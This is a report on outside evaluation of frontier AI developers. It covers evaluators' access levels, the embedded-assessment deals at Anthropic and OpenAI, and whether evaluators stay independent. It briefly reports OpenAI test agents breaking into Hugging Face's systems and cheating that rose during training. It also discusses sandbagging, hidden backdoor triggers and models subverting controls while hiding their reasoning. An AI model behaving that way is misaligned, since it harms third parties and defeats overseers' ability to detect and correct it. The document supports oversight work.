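Outside testers have often had very little time. Anthropic gave them about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, testers can run public benchmarks and try prompts they already have, but they have little time to design new tests, build the software a model needs to work as an agent, or find out why a test failed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. But during a longer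 test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the public may get a different version from the one tested.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it and the time allowed, and they divide access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can send requests and read the answers, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change the model's internal states and choose what the fine-tuning rewards.

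They then combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | What the evaluator can conclude | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including helpful-only and part-trained versions, with filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about its own test results, details of safeguards | Whether there are obvious weaknesses | A minor update or a low-risk model |
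| AL2 | Fine-tune it, control how it chooses words, see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Its test methods in detail, and the tools and settings of the deployed system | A more reliable estimate of the model's abilities and of how well the safeguards hold | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See and change its internal states, and test the filters separately | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules for employees' access | The most accurate estimate, plus a check on the developer's own claims | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

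Fine-tuning is probably the most useful addition at AL2. If a model fails a task but succeeds after a little extra training, it already had most of the ability the task requires, and an attacker who could fine-tune it might get the same result. METR, then called ARC Evals, could not fine-tune GPT-4.

White-box access could help evaluators detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. More prompting may not reveal this, but patterns in the model's internal activity might. Researchers using white-box methods on openly available models have found harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning had missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried these methods on a closed model.

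Information about the model can change how evaluators interpret a score. A low score in biology is easier to believe if the developer removed dangerous virology papers from the training data. If the developer also discloses how much such material remains in each language, evaluators can check whether it removed the English papers but missed the others. Sometimes developers disclose much less. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That was better than nothing, but METR couldn't verify the claim or tell from it whether the internal tests were any good.

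Time, model access and internal information often can't substitute for one another. An evaluator with one week won't have time to read thousands of pages of internal test results. Even with unlimited time, an evaluator with only black-box access may never find a backdoor, because they would have to guess the hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently.

Charnock and colleagues intend the levels as an interpretation of the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They treat AL1 as the minimum under the code but admit that others could read the code differently. They describe AL2 as having longer evaluation periods than AL1, yet both levels have the same minimum of 20 business days. The one-week tests of Claude Sonnet were too short to meet even AL1, the lowest level.

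The researchers think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers because companies have already let outsiders fine-tune models, see log-probabilities and examine several versions of their filters. But different companies provided this access at different times, often to government testers. Giving one evaluator all of it for every important release would be harder.

### From the model to the company

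Some of the risk from a frontier model comes from how its developer uses it. Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models. The danger depends on which systems a model can reach, who monitors it and what they do when something looks wrong. Even white-box access to the model alone would tell an evaluator little about these things.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the developer. If a company built a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, the copy would soon be out of date because the company changes those systems constantly, and evaluators would struggle to verify that it had ever been accurate. Onsite evaluators can compare documents with what they see people doing. They can also ask the engineer who built a system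 why it works as it does, and ask follow-up questions.

Working onsite can also benefit the developer. Remote evaluators need logins that work over the internet, whereas visitors can use the company's own computers in a room it controls, so the developer can let them see more with less security risk.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Evaluators also made short pilot stays inside Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies' chief executives promised any longer-term arrangement.

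Those promises came on 12 September 2026. Amodei proposed in an essay that AI companies bring in embedded evaluators, as a first step towards moderating the pace of AI development, and said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to do so. The evaluators would check that developers follow their published safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

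Charnock and colleagues define "employee-like" access as the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers. The definition is useful because an accountant and a senior researcher at the same company see very different material. The chief executives had left such details for negotiation. A month later, Reuters reported (via Channel NewsAsia) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in its negotiations.

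### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced the result of those talks as part of a three-tier system for outside evaluators. A first-tier evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A second-tier evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. A third-tier evaluator has similar publication rights and also gets employee-like access.

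METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. The six METR employees who received Anthropic computers and office space have roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture (the design of the network itself).

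Excluding customer data and lawyers' advice probably doesn't hinder METR much, though customers' real conversations could show how people misuse a model. Architecture is a harder case because it is among the most valuable secrets an AI company has but can also affect safety. If a company adopted a design in which models did more of their reasoning internally and less of it in readable text, people who monitor that text would catch less. METR might see the effects in its tests without learning the cause. Someone familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that disputes over information that is both commercially crucial and relevant to risk had led to redactions.

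Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to redact information, but only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Suppose METR finds that a safeguard is weak, and Anthropic removes the paragraph that explains the weakness because an attacker could use it. METR can still publish its conclusion and tell readers that the missing paragraph was important, or that it would have been safe to print. Readers can't check the evidence, but they will know that there is a dispute and roughly what it is about. METR's early agreements with developers did not allow it to tell outsiders anything.

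The first tier is much weaker. SecureBio, in this tier, needs the company's permission to publish its review of part of the August risk report. Anthropic's announcement lists four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence from the developer, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's current terms don't meet the last condition. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review, and describes its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage.

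METR's other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on different projects, can't see what the six see. This restriction makes sense for Anthropic, since METR also tests its competitors' models. But if the six find a problem that a colleague at METR understands better, they presumably can't show that colleague the confidential evidence.

METR's publications include two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before the new arrangement, so these reviews alone can't show how much employee-like access adds. METR could show the difference by publishing something about Anthropic that the company had not already written.

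### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators on 16 November. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task. OpenAI says they get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

| Evaluator | Main question | What OpenAI provides | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | Selected models and part-trained versions, training data, code, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
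| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's checks miss in its largest reinforcement-learning run? | Part-trained versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
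| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as OpenAI trains them? | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The agreement with Apollo is the most ambitious of the four. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The fourth claim supports the second and third, because finding no attempts in tests or internal use is much less reassuring if a model can hide the reasoning behind them.

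To examine the claims, Apollo will see training records and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because providing it is technically difficult. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find that promise hard to enforce, since almost any embarrassing document about a frontier model will also contain something commercially sensitive.

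Under Apollo's published terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to judge it. Its reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo could check the training records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken, but the public may learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something without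 learning what it was.

METR will be able to set its own priorities and design its own experiments, as long as they concern the chosen training run and stay within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. Misbehaviour can depend on what a particular run rewards, so finding nothing in the largest run would be weak evidence about a smaller one with different rewards.

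Transluce will check the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Members of its team will work onsite, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally. In the follow-on assessment planned for 2027, Transluce would also learn how OpenAI uses the test results when it decides whether to release a model.

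Some of this access goes beyond what researchers were proposing in January. Six weeks is about 30 business days and four months is more than 80, compared with 20 in the EU code. Goodfire will analyse the internals of a closed model, which sounds like the white-box access that apparently no outsider had been given. However, Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its access is less useful to the public than the same access would be for Apollo or METR.

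### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Critics argue that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which OpenAI staff the team can speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's description.

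The limits on talking to OpenAI's employees may be the most serious. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to them (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's descriptions of the tasks mention access to its researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI would therefore know about the contact before the employee could report a problem that management was ignoring.

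Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. Such messages can show who disagreed with a decision and what worried them, which official documents often leave out. An evaluator who reads only the documents may never learn which questions to ask. An employee would find it hard to do their job without Slack and with only a short list of colleagues they were allowed to talk to.

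thezvi is glad that the agreements exist and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but considers the access nothing like an employee's. None of the four, he points out, is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Transluce's planned work on release decisions would come closest, if it goes ahead.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three had worked closely with outside investigators and knew what information they needed, though as former employees they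 may have a grievance. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that was fair, the remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can ask for a formal statement about something they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

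Even if all of that is true, it doesn't settle the complaint, because Altman promised access like an employee's, not merely deep access. According to ITPro, OpenAI's announcement instead connects the programme to the company's commitment in September's White House accord. The four agreements look like a reasonable start on that commitment, but they don't yet meet Altman's promise. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to what Altman promised, though it applies to only one evaluator and excludes model architecture.

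### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. He told Global Security Mag, for *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners who rely on decades of established practice. Six people who receive as much information as employees could spend most of their time just keeping up. He still thinks the step is better than nothing. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told the same publication that it was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

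Inspectors in other industries do not get unlimited access either. Charnock and colleagues describe how the European Central Bank agrees on a scope and timetable before inspecting a bank. The inspected bank must then provide a lockable office with workstations, and the inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them. Read-only access would be too restrictive for some AI evaluators, who need to run experiments and perhaps fine-tune a model.

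OpenAI's approval of individual team members is not unusual in itself, since international nuclear inspectors accept similar conditions. A country must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends, partly to protect industrial secrets. The agency can send inspectors only to agreed points within facilities that the country has declared, and the country's officials may accompany them.

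But OpenAI also chose the four organisations and negotiated their tasks, whereas a country can't pick another agency to inspect its nuclear material, and a bank can't hire a different supervisor. Both AI companies invite their evaluators, and can offer the next assignment to someone else if an evaluator asks for too much. This makes even a sensible restriction harder to trust.

Nuclear and banking inspectors can also work from established rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold. There is no agreed measure of how well aligned a model should be, so an embedded evaluator has to work out what to look for as well as whether it is there. A fixed list of questions and documents therefore limits an evaluator more than it would a bank inspector.

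Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get any additional information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. They want assessments to continue all year, with detailed public reports at least every three months, and treat periodic visits as a temporary substitute. An evaluator could take a serious unresolved problem to the company's board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and later to a government agency if those bodies failed to act.

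By this standard, OpenAI's six-week and four-month engagements are temporary substitutes. Anthropic's pledge of an ongoing arrangement is closer to the recommendation. In banking and nuclear power, though, the law gives inspectors the right to enter, and a company can't revoke their access after a bad report.

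## Can an evaluator stay independent of the developer that supports it?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to the developer's models and documents, and permission to test again. The developer can therefore influence the evaluator without paying it or asking for changes to a report, if the evaluator expects to lose some of that access or permission after a harsh report.

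The evaluators have tried to set terms for this in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They published it on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 people have signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The signatories want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. They also say that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators. Evaluators should get the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to the relevant staff one-on-one.

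The signatories ask evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but they set no rule for when a person with a conflict must step aside. They also do not object to ordinary fees. One signatory, Rayan Krishnan, runs Vals AI, which charges developers for tests.

### Fees and donations

A bonus for a favourable finding would make a report worthless, and no evaluator defends one. Evaluators disagree about fixed fees.

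METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it bans gifts from their employees, which could be an indirect way for the companies to fund it. According to CNBC, it took no payment from OpenAI for a high-profile investigation in August 2026.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it does accept donations from the developers' other employees and from former employees, and that no donor provides a majority of its funding. He welcomes donations from these current and former employees because they "know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute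 for independent AI safety audits*.

An engineer who thinks their employer is careless can therefore help fund AVERI's work on the problem, but not METR's. The same engineer may also own shares in the company that would lose value after a damaging report. A dozen such donors have much less power over an evaluator than one company giving the same total, so AVERI's exception for them is probably a small risk. METR's rule is easier to explain to a suspicious reader, though.

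Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a policy of generally asking clients to pay fair market value. Apollo refuses contingent fees. It also refuses grants and investments, outside its contracts, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it recuses any staff member with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Preferring fees to gifts makes some sense because a reader can ask what a company bought with a fee, while the purpose of a gift may be vague, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract.

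Readers can take a developer's funding into account only if they know about it. When Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for the problems. It added an acknowledgement on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch's *Funders* now lists OpenAI's part in the benchmark.

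Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems for its own checks. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

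There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But people who read the benchmark paper in November had no way to know that OpenAI, one of the companies competing on the test, had commissioned it and could see most of the questions. Epoch now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It has continued to work for OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and it openly invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Disclosure lets readers consider these ties when they judge Epoch's results, but it doesn't weaken the ties.

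### Does free use of models count as payment?

METR and AVERI both refuse developers' money but accept free use of their models. AVERI gets credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research. METR calls its free tokens "significant" but doesn't give their dollar value on its website.

There are good reasons to treat free tokens differently from cash. An evaluator can't pay salaries with tokens, and if it had to buy them, it would be passing its donors' money to the companies it tests. An evaluator that receives tokens from several competing developers could also do without any one developer's support, at least for its general work.

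However, METR also uses its free tokens for research and engineering. These tokens are worth money to METR because a model that writes its software does work it might otherwise have to pay for. Suppose an evaluator spends $12 million a year in cash and also uses $3 million worth of free tokens, including $1 million worth to test the donors' models. That $1 million is part of giving the evaluator access to the models. The other $2 million is a subsidy that covers a seventh of the evaluator's other costs ($2 million out of $14 million).

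A subsidy of that size could influence an evaluator, but the evaluator would survive without it. Losing access to unreleased models would be much worse, because no donor can replace that access. The access therefore probably matters more than the free model use that accompanies it. An evaluator could answer most of the objection by publishing how much it gets from each company and paying for the tokens it uses in its own research.

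### Accenture's two kinds of business with Anthropic

In an interview with CNBC, Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, asked whether an auditor's business would dry up after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large labs for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour. The signatories of the open letter want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and funded so that they can count on their income even after an unflattering report.

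Accenture has more to lose than the embedded evaluation work that Anthropic pays Faculty to do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. The group helps Accenture's clients adopt Claude. If Faculty reports that Claude's safeguards are poor, Accenture's consultants will have to recommend Claude to clients who have read the report.

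The open letter asks that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers. The word "other" allows an evaluation fee, but on a plain reading the joint business group breaks the condition. The letter doesn't name Accenture.

Accenture's size may not keep it independent of Anthropic. It has thousands of other clients and a reputation to protect, and it could lose this contract far more easily than Apollo could lose one of the same size. But a contract that is minor for Accenture could be very important to Faculty. Size did not keep the accounting firm Arthur Andersen independent of the energy company Enron, which it audited. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls that Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and looked away when signs of fraud appeared. Enron paid Andersen about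 $52 million in 2000 for auditing and other services. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a great deal of money to the partners who looked after Enron.

After Enron, US law barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Under a similar rule, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Claude and selling help with it. A weaker remedy would separate the two businesses so that nobody who profits from Claude's sales could set Faculty's budget or edit its findings. Either remedy would depend on the terms of the deal, and Anthropic said in September that it was still working out the details of access and reporting.

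### Control of access and publication

A developer can decide what an evaluator investigates even without paying it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to address it. OpenAI examined the training on its own and disclosed that complex cheating had become more common during one run. The disclosure was embarrassing, so OpenAI was evidently not using the limit to hide everything unpleasant, but the investigators could not check its account.

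Four months later, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Apollo look at training records. An evaluator can therefore gain access by negotiating patiently, but while it negotiates, it has a reason to avoid annoying the company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, cannot deal with the hope of future access.

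Some security precautions that would help keep developers' secrets from rivals could also make evaluators more dependent on those developers. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, companies and evaluators have discussed having lab employees watch embedded teams, and stopping an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Lab staff may say less to an evaluator while a colleague is watching, and an evaluator that could work for only one developer at a time would have no other work with developers to rely on if that one dropped it.

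Technology can reduce a developer's control over an evaluation by hiding the test questions from it. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's API normally reveals its questions, so the developer could train later versions to do well on them. In a pilot that AVERI reported in August 2026, specially encrypted hardware ran one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on questions Google couldn't see. AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, but it could decrypt and grade the answers by itself. MINT Research notes that AVERI could not inspect all of the code and that Google's own services helped to verify the hardware, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

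AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and no safety score was made public. Even if a developer doesn't interfere with a test like this, the public may learn nothing about the model from it. The developer's power over publication is a separate problem, and it affects new evaluators most. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before, while the two sides establish a working relationship. During that period, a new evaluator may need Anthropic's approval to publish criticism of the company.

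Even METR gave Anthropic an opportunity to review and edit the summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. Review can correct factual mistakes, but readers of an edited summary can't tell whether the company also made it less critical. The signatories of the open letter would let a developer request only time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property, security, public safety, or the privacy of customers and other individuals.

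### Colleagues, friends and future employers

People who know how to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one. They may still have friends there, or hope to go back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes people moving between AI companies, the charities that fund evaluators, and the evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, previously worked for OpenAI and then Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman also points out that some of the billionaires behind the charities have invested in AI companies. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

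He doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding, and says his point is about the structure rather than anyone's intentions. That seems fair. But a rule excluding everyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer would exclude many of the people best able to spot a misleading answer from a developer.

AEF-1 is narrower. According to Bak-Coleman, the question on its checklist is whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while assessing the company in 2026, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is where Bak-Coleman found the case. He could not find a similar disclosure on the checklist for Tom Cunningham, who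 had left OpenAI for METR and was credited in a report that covered OpenAI.

The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Evaluators could easily adopt a similar period and also ask about talks over future jobs. They could also borrow a rule from American heart specialists, who let a panel member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. This rule would be relevant to Goodfire, which is analysing OpenAI's models and received investment from Anthropic in April 2025. A stake held by a developer's rival might make an evaluator too harsh on that developer, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

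METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is broader than the checklist. Its test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that test, an evaluator who is discussing a job with the company should probably stop working on the assessment, not just disclose the talks. But METR is so small that recusing one specialist may leave nobody who can do the work as well. Brundage, some of whose staff helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more ambitious one.

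Evaluators also need to talk to people inside the company, and these contacts are central to the dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI had fired them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him, other ex-employees or third parties.

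OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them, and it announced those contracts the following month. Both sides could be right about the main facts if the researchers gave evaluators information that they thought the work required but that OpenAI had not authorised them to share. An outsider can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A written agreement, made before the work began, on what employees could tell an evaluator would have protected both sides. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

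### Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer

Most of these problems would be smaller if the developer could not choose its own evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund to which each leading developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and regularly rotate them between companies. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested a looser rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

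Koivula and Tlaie say research on financial auditing shows that dependence on the client biases findings in management's favour. The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

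The researchers changed several things at once, so the results can't be attributed to the pool alone. The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy in AI testing. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions. A shared fund for AI could at least pay a second team to repeat the tests that have clear answers, such as whether a model can break into a particular network.

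If six developers each spent $50 billion a year, the proposed levy would raise $150 million, enough for 500 researchers at the $300,000 a year used earlier. That is more than ten times METR's current staff, but the $150 million is less than Anthropic alone expects to put into its partnership with Accenture in an average year. A company unhappy with its assessor could leave a voluntary fund, so a legal requirement would be safer. The fund would also need a manager that developers don't control. Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund's original management by the Meridian Institute as a model, but the industry's own forum has since taken over that job. A fund that pays for an evaluator's time may also be unable to make a developer open its records.

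Until somebody builds such a fund, evaluators that refuse industry money must rely mostly on donors and governments, which keeps them small. This is the practical objection to METR's policy. Apollo defends charging fees partly because it wants evaluation to grow into something like the larger, established industries. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient for that growth. A developer that releases models every few weeks can produce more work than METR's staff could check. Donors can also have power over the evaluators they fund. Epoch received over $22 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, and would surely find it hard to do without that money.

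Donors' large commitments to METR in 2026 weaken the objection. Paid firms could run the many tests that others can repeat and check, while groups that take no industry money handle questions where the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, such as whether a developer's safety case is convincing. But Anthropic currently has a paid firm, Faculty, assessing whether its models will behave in line with human values, which is one of the hardest questions in the field to check.

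## Do outside tests find things that developers miss?

Even a fully independent evaluator may only confirm what a developer already knew. That gives the public a second opinion, but it matters more for safety whether outsiders correct the developer's mistakes or discover dangers it missed. Corrections are the easiest to document, because METR has published detailed objections to several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

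### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company was mainly concerned with AI research, since a model that could do it alone might speed up the development of more dangerous models. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

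Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes flaws in Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 1%. Anthropic told staff at the top of the survey that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and labelled the key table as covering abilities "we don't expect to see". It then sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that these messages put strong pressure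 on anyone, but METR had only summaries of them.

Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from Anthropic, so the company had the right information and had misreported it. METR dropped the objection from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

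METR's objection to the argument itself matters more than one missing answer. Anthropic had only tried to rule out full automation, but according to METR, progress could speed up enormously without it if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for automated AI research, though Anthropic may have changed it for reasons other than METR's objection.

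Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of the flaws critical. Anthropic was apparently right about the risk, but part of the evidence for that came only after it had released the model.

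METR's review took two months and came out on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the review nor the February section covered.

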